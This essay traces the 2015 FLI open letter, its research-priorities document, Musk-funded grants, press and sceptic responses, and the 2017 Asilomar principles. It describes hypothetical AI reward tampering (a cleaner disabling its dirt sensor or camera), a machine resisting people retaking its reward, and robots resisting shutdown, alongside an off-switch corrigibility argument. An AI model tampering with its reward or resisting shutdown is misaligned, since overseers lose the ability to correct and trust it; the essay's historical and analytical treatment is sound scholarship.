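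The document discusses reward manipulation under validity. The drafters compared it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a vacuum cleaner earns its reward from a sensor that registers dirt, a clever one may find it easier to tamper with the sensor than to clean. Omohundro had expected something close to the reverse, that almost all systems would protect "their utility measurement systems from corruption". The two claims are compatible, because a machine whose goal is clean floors has reason to keep its sensor accurate, while one whose goal is the reward itself has reason to tamper with it. The drafters were writing about reinforcement learning, which risks producing the second kind. They cited *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom compared such a machine to an addict, who still has to secure his supply. He argued that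 a machine that controlled its own reward might go to great lengths to stop people from taking it back. The document leaves out that argument, so the problem reads like a fault in a measuring instrument.

The drafters cited their most dramatic sources in the item on self-modifying systems, which might improve themselves "possibly many times in succession". These were Good's paper on the intelligence explosion and a 1993 paper in which Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Omohundro had asked more soberly whether self-improving systems would "behave as intended even after many generations". The document treats this as a question about verification, which involves a difficulty from mathematical logic that MIRI had been working on.

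Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that a machine rewrites itself only when it can prove the new version safe, and that the new version will likewise act only on what it can prove. To approve the new version, the old one has to show that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the old version would be proving its own rules sound, which Gödel's result forbids. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but after enough rewrites the rules would be too weak to prove much. The drafters wrote that nobody yet knew whether or how this could be overcome. A logician could work on the problem without taking a position on whether AI will end the human era.

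In all four cases, the document keeps the mechanism but leaves out the victims. It also makes weaker claims. Omohundro wrote that the robot "will" do these things, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark twice began with "It has been argued that" and named who had argued it only in the references. They also asked under what conditions acquiring resources really is the best strategy, and proposed experiments on simple systems to find out. Some of this was tact, but it was also fairer to treat the question as open in 2015, because I. J. Good, Vinge and Omohundro had offered arguments without experiments.

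Later researchers translated the document's neutral wording back into terms of long-term risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda explicitly about existential risk, describes many of its directions as possible approaches to the broader priorities of the 2015 document.

### The intelligence explosion comes last

Superintelligence gets its own paragraph only at the end of the section on control, as the last research topic in the document. The document reports that past and current projects on the future of AI had highlighted research on superintelligence as "potentially valuable", rather than recommending it on its own authority. It then quotes two of those projects at greater length than any other source.

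The research priorities document quotes the AAAI panel's sceptical verdict on the intelligence explosion, but shortens it. An ellipsis replaces the words in which Horvitz and Selman extended the scepticism to a "coming singularity" and to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Dropping "singularity" fits the vocabulary of the rest of the document. The other omission matters more, because the quotation appears in a section about losing control, which the panel had explicitly doubted. It would be harsh to call this deceptive, since the panel's two chairs both commented on the drafts and the quotation still opens with scepticism. But a reader would have thought the panel more open to the possibility of losing control than it was.

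The other quotation comes from the founding memo of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, Horvitz's *Reflections and Framing* (2014). On Stanford's site, the sentence about superintelligences that threaten humanity begins "Some have speculated that". The drafters started their quotation after those words, though they introduced it as a matter of "concerns over the possibility". They also quoted Horvitz's last question as asking what research would help to address "the possibility of" a dangerous superintelligence, while on the site he asks how to address "concerns about" one. They cited a separate white paper, so Horvitz may have reworded the memo later.

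This is the only place where the document raises the possibility that AI might "threaten humanity", and it does so by quoting a Microsoft research director who was asking whether that could happen. Sceptics who objected to the paragraph would also have had to disagree with their own professional society and with Stanford.

The word "singularity" does not occur in the eight pages of text. It appears only in the references, in the titles of works by Vinge, Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers and Murray Shanahan, and in the name of the summit where Omohundro spoke. Seven of the 95 references are papers on MIRI's website, and the document cites them only in the long-term part. Because the citations are numbered, a reader of the passage on self-improving systems saw "[28, 87]" and had to turn to the references to find Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's singularity.

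### The home insurance argument

Someone who thinks human-level AI unlikely needs a reason to pay for research on it, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared the research to insuring a house. They accepted that researchers disagreed widely about whether the efforts to build such AI would succeed in the foreseeable future. But to justify "a modest investment", they argued, the probability need only be "non-negligible", just as people insure homes that will probably never burn down. Let p be the probability that the efforts succeed, L the loss people are insuring against, and C the cost of the research. The research is then worth its cost if

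p × L > C

The drafters gave no figures, but the inequality holds for many values. If p is 1 per cent, L is a trillion dollars and C is ten million dollars, p × L is ten billion dollars, a thousand times the cost. The research would break even at a probability of one in 100,000. A trillion dollars is surely too low a figure if the possible loss includes everyone's life.

A sceptic could still reply that p is negligible. The drafters doubted that many would do so with great confidence, "given the track record of such predictions", and gave two examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of power from atoms "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". A space probe flew past Venus in 1962, but nobody has yet travelled to another planet, so whether Woolley was wrong depends partly on whether he meant travel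 by people. The examples are also selective, since experts in AI have mostly predicted success too early, as the field's founders did in 1955. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are much more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. Whether someone expects surprises or disappointment depends on whether they think of Rutherford or the AI winters.

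The argument in the research priorities document requires only that confident denials be unreliable, even if Rutherford was not typical. Brooks gave that claim some support when he concluded that everyone was guessing, since people who are guessing are not entitled to say that p is practically zero.

The insurance comparison treats building human-level AI as equivalent to the house burning down, but a sceptic may expect AI researchers to succeed without causing a disaster. Insurance also pays whenever the house burns down, whereas research may find nothing useful. A smoke alarm with an untested design would be a closer comparison. The inequality therefore needs two more terms: d, the probability that human-level AI would cause the loss if nobody did the research, and r, the share of that danger that research done now would remove.

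p × d × r × L > C

With the earlier figures and d at 10 per cent, the left side comes to ten million dollars if r is 1 per cent, and the research only just pays for itself. If r is 0.01 per cent, ten million dollars of research buys a hundred thousand dollars' worth of safety. The thousandfold margin disappears in both cases, although the probability of human-level AI has not changed.

The objection that it was too early to study these problems is mostly about r. Horvitz's memo mentions anxiety that "some consider premature or erroneous", and the two adjectives concern different terms. People who think the anxiety is erroneous believe that p or d is tiny, while those who think it is premature may accept that neither is tiny but doubt that anyone can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. Recent history supported that doubt. Selman noted in his slides that nobody had predicted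 the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. A safety researcher in 2000 might well have prepared for the wrong kind of machine. But the same failure of prediction also weakens any confident claim that p is small.

Sceptics often state the objection as a date. In 2016, GeekWire summarized the first report of Stanford's study as advice to put away nightmares of a robot uprising for at least the next 15 years. Such a forecast lowers the near-term probability but doesn't address how long the research would take. If the research needs 20 years, starting it 15 years ahead would be too late.

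Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explicitly replied that p need only be non-negligible, which does not answer a doubt about r. They were tentative about r. They thought that work on corrigible systems "appears tractable and useful". They also noted that "little work has been done" on how a machine's learned concepts would carry over to radically new situations, and took this to suggest that research might be useful. It might equally suggest that nobody had known where to begin, which is how Russell himself had explained the neglect of the subject a year earlier.

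Their better reply is in the arrangement of the document. If the long-term problems extend the short-term ones, much of the research has a value today, which we can call B, and the condition becomes

B + p × d × r × L > C

For verified software or better specifications, B alone may exceed C, in which case a sceptic can set p at zero and still approve the grant. This is probably why so many sceptics found the document unobjectionable. The reply covers some items much better than others. Driverless cars did not need a way around Gödel's theorem, so B is close to nothing for MIRI's work on self-modifying systems, and the case for that work depends on a value of r that the drafters did not argue for.

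### What the drafters changed by December

The document appeared as an article in *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015, and the drafters posted a nearly identical copy in February 2016. Both versions kept the four headings, the vacuum cleaner example, the insurance argument and the ellipsis in the AAAI panel quotation unchanged.

Several changes correct or clarify the January version. That version described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do, as assuming that the person is "a reinforcement learner itself". *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, as printed in the magazine, says the person need only be "rational or nearly rational". It also explains more fully why a machine could not simply follow the law as written. Legislators assume that the people who interpret the law share a background of values,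 which an artificial agent may lack.

The passage on autonomous weapons became firmer. In January the drafters asked how such weapons might fit into a chain of command so that responsibility and liability "be distributed". By December they wanted responsibility and liability to "remain associated with specific human actors", and they had added a question about whether oppressors and terrorists would favour such weapons. They made no comparable changes to the passages on superintelligence.

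The magazine version added that Rutherford made his mistake less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard's "invention of the nuclear chain reaction". Szilard had only the idea that day, and the first reactor was built nine years later. The magazine also replaced the numbered references with names and dates, so Good, Vinge and Bostrom were named in the sentences that cited them. Small improvements in AI that were "worth large sums of money" in January had "significant economic value" in the magazine. The magazine was probably responsible for that change, since *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, as posted in February, referred to money again.

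The conclusion changed most. In January it was two sentences long and ended with the hope that AI would remain robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The drafters replaced that last phrase with a report that people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they said they "vigorously contest". They added that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's future impact is beneficial, and said they believed this was possible.

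The article's sentence about duty goes further than the letter, whose signers called such research important and timely but did not tell anyone to do it. Yet the article presents the letter's signatures as support for "the research priorities outlined here", although most of the signers had signed before that sentence appeared in print.

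## What the letter brought, and how the press, industry and sceptics received it

On 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter came out, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. The word "safety" is not in the letter, so Musk credited the researchers with a stronger statement than they had signed.

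In FLI's announcement of the grants, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) wrote that seeing such widespread agreement had moved Musk to give. FLI had an interest in telling the story that way, and Musk probably needed little persuading. He had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and had spoken at San Juan on the intelligence explosion. CSER (2015) welcomed the gift as coming from one of its own advisers. But the letter let Musk present the money as support for scientists. He partly undercut that message in the video announcing the gift by saying that one could construct scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science added the remark as an update to an article arguing that the letter was no cause for fear.

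### Where the money went

According to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016), FLI released its call for proposals on 22 January. The call offered about $6 million in a first round, in project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for AI policy centres.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) was much blunter than the letter. It followed the hopeful sentence about civilisation and human intelligence with a worry about people "being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether", and then with the *Independent* article's warning about humanity's last event, which FLI restored once it had the signatures and the money. It also gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Near-term projects qualified if their solutions were likely to be important first steps towards long-term ones.

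The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that about 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners and planned to give them about $7 million. It kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out most promising. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million, perhaps because FLI still had to check the awards after announcing them.

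Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the first round, after its staff concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it decided to contribute. Its money also let FLI fund one-year projects without leaving Musk's money for later years unallocated, since his terms required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years.

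The call set rough shares by subject: half for computer science, a fifth for policy, and the rest split equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics. It set no shares for near-term and long-term work, but some projects clearly fit one or the other. Among the near-term projects, Michael Webb of Stanford studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and Heather Roff studied human control of AI-driven weapons. Among the long-term ones, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and another team planned to model the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate how likely each step was.

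Two of the long-term projects took opposite views of using proofs to let a machine trust a rewritten version of itself. One team wanted to write software for agents that get partly around the obstacle Gödel's theorem poses to this. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, considered the proof-based approach unrealistic and proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves, test them against experience and drop the ones that fail.

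Other projects addressed both short-term and long-term problems, which was an aim of the research priorities document. One concerned program synthesis, in which a user describes a goal and software writes a program to meet it. If a user asked for a word that starts with the letter "a", the software might return just "a", which satisfies the request but isn't useful. The researchers wanted the software to work out what the user meant, a problem that also arises with the vacuum cleaner and the paperclip machine.

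The largest award probably went to the centre that Bostrom's institute and CSER were to run together. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists that award at $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and the one for Roff's study at $136,000. The letter never mentioned superintelligence, but its signers helped bring about a programme that paid several teams to study it.

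Most of the other grants were small. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was part of the reason the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, which produced most of the progress in AI that followed.

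By April 2017 FLI credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers, and with 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended. These figures don't measure how much of the work was new. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The broad terms of the letter and the research priorities document made such proposals easy to write, because researchers could describe almost any work on reliable software as making AI "robust and beneficial".

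### From "pitfalls" to the end of mankind

CNET covered the letter under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines" (Statt, 2015). The article opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it put that machine decades away. Statt wrote that the signers had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The signers had recommended research but pledged nothing, and the letter does not mention coordination or losing control.

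The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong on two counts, since the signers had neither made a pledge nor proposed to rein anything in. The article quoted the letter fairly, but to describe the danger it used an interview from the previous month, in which Hawking had said that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* described the proposal as an attempt to avoid building mechanised Horsemen of the Apocalypse. After Musk's gift, The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

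Other reporters kept close to the text. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, listed weapons, the liabilities of driverless cars and loss of control as subjects that the signers thought deserved research. CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* went through the research priorities document heading by heading, including verification and the seL4 kernel. Its intended readers were IT managers, who could presumably use the details.

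The letter's mild wording limited what reporters could quote from it, but had little other effect on their coverage. Because the letter did not define "pitfalls", reporters had to look elsewhere to find out what they were, and Hawking and Musk had already described them vividly. FLI, the organisation behind the letter, described itself at the time as working "to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", a phrase that the Monitor quoted. Although the letter did not use the word "risk", FLI's stated purpose and Hawking's signature made headlines about the end of the world likely.

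A few headlines aren't evidence of how most readers understood the letter, and a blunter text might well have produced worse headlines. The wording also protected the signers, because a researcher at Google or Facebook who was embarrassed by CNET could point to four harmless paragraphs. FLI kept trying to distance itself from the films. It announced the July grants the week *Terminator Genisys* opened, and Tegmark told reporters that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues". The Oxford Martin School's headline about "evil AI" concerned the same grants. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles were becoming somewhat more accurate and sympathetic, but it wasn't sure how large the change was or whether the grants had contributed.

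### The sceptics reply

Later in 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz, two of the letter's first three signers, set out their own position in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing. They attributed the warnings about human survival to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science", and thought that AI had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence.

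Their technical objection to an intelligence explosion came from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many planning and reasoning problems, the work grows exponentially. If each extra step in a plan doubles the work, a machine with a million times more computing power can plan only about twenty steps further, because doubling twenty times multiplies the work by about a million. A machine that redesigned itself to be much faster might therefore gain little real ability. Selman had made a similar point to Popular Science, saying that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood such barriers better than newcomers did.

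This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without limit, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines can far surpass people. The limits apply to human brains too. They mostly concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a good approximate plan is often enough to win. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that machines which redesign themselves "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They also pointed out that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

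Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk to be "very small and far in the future". They considered five nearer dangers more important: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They named the problem of literal instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. For example, a driverless car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might do 125 miles an hour. They remarked that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on the same theme. They proposed that machines should work out what people mean, and stop to "ask for directions" when unsure.

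Their article was consistent with the letter they had signed. A scientist could take "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" seriously and still think that Musk and Hawking were worrying about the wrong thing. Dietterich also won one of the July grants, for work on systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee.

Oren Etzioni, another signer, went further in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked 193 Fellows of AAAI, the society's most distinguished members, when they expected researchers to achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5 per cent of them considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

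Etzioni had asked respondents when superintelligence would arrive, but his headline was about danger. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years may fear it more than someone who expects it in twenty, and three quarters of the respondents thought it would arrive eventually. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November, under the headline "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They argued that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close, and that Etzioni had not answered it. They also pointed to Müller and Bostrom's survey, which, unlike Etzioni's, had asked about good and bad outcomes. Etzioni had criticised the way that survey chose its respondents, and both surveys were small.

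The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, gave an annual mock "Luddite Award", named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In January 2016 it gave the award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and it had named Musk and Hawking as examples.

Russell thought this an odd use of "Luddite", since it would cover Alan Turing and Bill Gates. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared it to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for saying that fission reactions need to be controlled. The comparison is a good answer to the charge of hostility to technology, because engineers can want reactors to be safe without opposing them. But it doesn't show that AI is like a reactor. Nuclear engineers knew what an uncontrolled reaction looked like, while people still disagreed about whether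 AI posed a comparable danger.

The award also suggests that careful wording had limited effect. FLI had avoided alarming terms, but critics targeted what its best-known supporters said elsewhere.

### A letter that asked for a ban

On 28 July 2015 FLI released a second open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. According to The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built*, more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by its release, along with Musk, Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, noted that the letter was much more forceful than the January one.

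The weapons letter contained nearly everything that the drafters had kept out of the January letter. It warned of a global arms race ending in cheap weapons for terrorists and dictators, and predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". It answered the best opposing argument, that robots would spare soldiers' lives, by saying that they would also make it easier to go to war. It also demanded that governments act. Hassabis and LeCun signed both letters.

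So AI researchers, including some at large companies, were willing to sign a forecast and a prohibition when they believed in them. The subject, not a general reluctance to commit themselves, was why they had agreed on so little in January. Most of them could already see how to build an autonomous weapon, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build a superintelligence. The ban would also have affected them very little, because it applied to governments and arms makers and left the research of Google and Facebook alone. The letter even gave researchers a selfish reason to sign, warning that AI weapons might cause a public backlash against the whole field.

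FLI may not have been able to get the same names for a specific text about superintelligence, because a rule on that would have applied to DeepMind's own work. The comparison suggests that a text can be specific when its signers agree on the facts and somebody else has to obey it. Even then, the drafters needed some flexible terms, such as "offensive" and "meaningful human control", which left diplomats plenty to argue over. Two years later, FLI returned to the arms race in one of the Asilomar principles.

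### What the letter caused

People who credit the letter with later events often mean the conference or Musk's money. The best evidence for an effect of the letter itself concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director there, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, according to a review by Open Philanthropy. Russell then argued for including language like that of FLI's call for grant proposals in an NSF call for research. Open Philanthropy also guesses that a programme on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, may have been connected to the interest around FLI's grants, but says it has no specific information.

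FLI's grant programme also clearly helped with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which six researchers, three of them at Google, published in June 2016. The paper gave the field much of its working vocabulary. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its own camera so as to see no mess. In the acknowledgements, the six thank the programme for supporting one of them, Paul Christiano. The programme also supported a workshop that another, Jacob Steinhardt, ran that summer. A third, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had sat on the panel that chose the grants. But the paper might have been written without the programme, since Christiano was already working on the subject when he signed the letter and Google employed half of the group.

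The evidence that the letter led to new university centres is mixed. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge received £1 million directly from the programme, but Bostrom's institute and CSER both existed before the letter. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, nearly as much as FLI's whole first round. Its staff had been talking to Russell about such work since early 2014, so they might have paid for a centre anyway, but working with FLI on the grants gave them a close look at the researchers who might staff one.

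The evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015, is thinner. Its founders promised to advance AI in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", wording that could have come from the letter. Musk had been in San Juan, and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, had signed as a Google employee. But a shared word like "benefit" is weak evidence, and Musk and Altman had enough reason to found OpenAI without the letter. Musk had been uneasy about Google's control of DeepMind since 2014, and Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

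In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, whose full name ended with "to Benefit People and Society". Its first two chairs were Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, who had both helped organise the San Juan conference. The partnership's vocabulary and people make a link with FLI more plausible than in OpenAI's case. But Horvitz had been setting up bodies to study the effects of AI since 2008, and the companies had their own reasons to show that they could behave responsibly before governments took an interest.

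## The Asilomar conference and how the 23 principles were chosen

By the end of 2016, a Stanford committee, the White House and the engineering association IEEE had each published advice on how to develop AI. FLI wanted to know how much of this advice the field could agree on. In January 2017 it brought more than 150 people to the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast, where they heard several days of talks and voted on a list of principles.

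### The grantees' workshop

The researchers FLI had funded in 2015 met first, on 4 and 5 January, to report on their work. The programme, which Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017*, followed the headings of the research priorities document fairly closely, with sessions on learning human values, on verification and safe self-modification, and on control. The panels were blunter than the document. One discussed whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none, "takeoff" meaning the period in which a self-improving machine overtakes people. Another, a "red team" (a group that looks for ways a plan might fail), discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence. Its five members included Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Yudkowsky was on no panel at the main conference, although he had been on the intelligence explosion panel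 in San Juan.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who attended, wrote about the event a month later in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He described a new approach to the shutdown problem that Omohundro had raised with his chess robot. A robot that is unsure what people want has less reason to resist being switched off, because it can treat someone's attempt to do so as evidence that it has misunderstood what they want.

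Suppose such a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected gain is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch to an owner who can tell a good plan from a bad one, the expected gain is 6 points, because the owner will stop the bad plan. The robot therefore does better by its own estimate if it lets itself be switched off, as long as the owner's judgement is good.

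Alexander got the impression that the technical people at the conference thought this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. He took that as support for Bostrom's view that safety research has to start early. It is a better argument than the comparison with home insurance because it identifies something engineers would find hard to add at the end.

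### One afternoon on superintelligence

The main conference ran from Friday 6 to Sunday 8 January and covered its subjects in the same order as the San Juan conference. After opening talks by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Bengio, Russell and others, Friday afternoon was about jobs and income. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, Suleyman of DeepMind and Norvig of Google joined a panel on how AI was changing work. Google's Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman discussed the wider economy with the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman talked about what makes people happy.

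On Saturday morning Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave talks on whether and how researchers might create human-level AI. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Bengio, Etzioni and others, including researchers from IBM and Apple. FLI had done well to get some of these people, since LeCun and Bengio had apparently not been in San Juan and Etzioni had published his article against Bostrom only four months earlier.

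The Saturday afternoon program was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks, and Tegmark moderated a panel of nine: Musk, Russell, Bostrom, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Selman, Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. Amodei, Legg, MIRI's Nate Soares and others then discussed what researchers could already do about superintelligence.

The Sunday morning sessions covered law, policy and ethics. Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch sat on the policy panel with Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the American intelligence services. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher known for her criticism of how companies use AI, discussed the law with Sam Altman and Google's Kent Walker.

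Alexander thought the order of the programme made it easier for sceptics to attend. FLI had "sandwiched" an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle of several days on weapons, biased algorithms and jobs. He joked that researchers could tell their friends they were going to hear about Go players who had lost their jobs to DeepMind's program, and had listened to Musk only because they were in the area. The organisers did not give this as their reason, but at both conferences they put superintelligence in one session out of five, after a morning on human-level AI, so the order was almost certainly deliberate.

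Alexander also thought that the conference had created common knowledge that research on AI's goals was valuable, meaning that everybody knew it, knew that everybody else knew it, and so on. One of the best-received talks, on "breaking the taboo" around AI safety, included the story of a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else. After a hall full of famous researchers had applauded a call to end the taboo, people like these had less reason to hide their interest.

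But people also clap out of politeness, and may then mistake each other's politeness for conviction. Alexander wrote that the common knowledge was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". In the same passage, though, he called the effort to make the subject normal "wildly successful".

### From a pile of reports to a vote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its description of what the principles were for. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes part of the original version of the web page *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), in which the organisers hoped to provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". FLI later rewrote the page. It is still dated 18 January 2017, but it now describes the list as having "since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles" and gives the purpose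 of the conference as discerning the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". Vague wording matters more in a text that people use to govern AI than in material for discussion.

The rewritten page also gives the fullest account of the drafting. The organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then made a long list of opinions on how to manage them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who attended, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he signed the principles partly because FLI had made "a meta-analysis" of proposals from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House instead of starting again.

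The organisers then reduced the long list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and for points they could simplify. This favoured ideas shared by several reports, before any participant had voted. An idea from only one report could still return, because FLI surveyed the attendees before the conference and asked for improvements and additional principles. FLI revised the list significantly after reading their replies.

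At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list and wrote detailed comments. They produced several new principles, improved old ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. Alexander remembered this as a lunch session at which "a bunch of geniuses" debated "generic platitudes". A Harvard philosophy professor moderated his table and led it to answers that seemed to him, in hindsight, obviously correct. Some of his friends at other tables rolled their eyes and some became very emotional, and according to his girlfriend other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The strength of these reactions suggests that at least some participants thought the wording mattered.

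Lin told Gizmodo that participants often spoke of matching AI to human values but seldom asked which values those were. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question. Avoiding it also made agreement easier, because two people with opposite values can both want machines to follow human values.

Finally, FLI surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) described the resulting principles as "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars". "Agreed" is fair, but the description overstates the attendees' part in developing the principles, since FLI's organisers chose the reports, wrote the list the groups worked from and ran both surveys.

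### What 90 per cent requires

FLI kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of the participants supported it. Gizmodo reported the same threshold in 2017, so it was not a later addition to the story. FLI's account does not give the number of voters. If there were 120, 13 objectors could block a principle, compared with 60 under a simple majority. FLI's attendance list has 157 entries, including one unidentified person. If all 157 voted, blocking a principle took 16 objectors.

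When the groups had written several versions of a principle, the version with the least to object to was the most likely to be adopted. The table uses invented sentences and votes to show why. In this example, 60 of the 120 voters are worried about superintelligence, 40 are undecided and 20 are sceptical.

| Version | Worried (60) | Undecided (40) | Sceptical (20) | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
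| AI could cause human extinction, so laboratories must prepare now | 60 | 25 | 0 | 71% |
| Laboratories should prepare for catastrophes caused by AI | 60 | 38 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Precautions against AI risks should match the size of the risk | 56 | 40 | 18 | 95% |

A simple majority would pass all three sentences. With a 90 per cent threshold, only the one about matching precautions to risks would pass, even though it has the fewest votes from the worried half.

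The threshold also makes it harder for sentences with several claims to pass. Suppose 96 per cent of voters accept each of three claims, and those who object to one are no more likely than anyone else to object to another. About 88 per cent (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96) would accept all three, so a sentence combining them would fail even though each claim would pass easily alone. This may be one reason the principles are so short.

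The rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone supported the whole list. With 120 voters, each of the 23 principles could pass with 12 people against it. That allows 276 objections in total, enough for every voter to have rejected two of the principles that FLI published in the conference's name. There were probably fewer objections in practice, and the same people probably made several of them. Support also counted the same whether or not a signer liked what a principle implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list even though he was bothered by the principle that advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He told FLI that he agreed with the sentence as a scientist, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from unemployment and terrorism.

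There seems to be no public record of which proposals failed. FLI mentions the new principles and the competing versions but gives no example of either. The closest thing to evidence of a rejected wording is a remark by Rossi, who was on the organising committee. The principle on value alignment covers only "highly autonomous" systems, and she told FLI that she would be "even more general than what you've written", to include systems that help a person decide. If a version like hers was on the ballot, it lost to a narrower one. That would fit the rule, because a narrower principle demands less and is therefore easier to accept.

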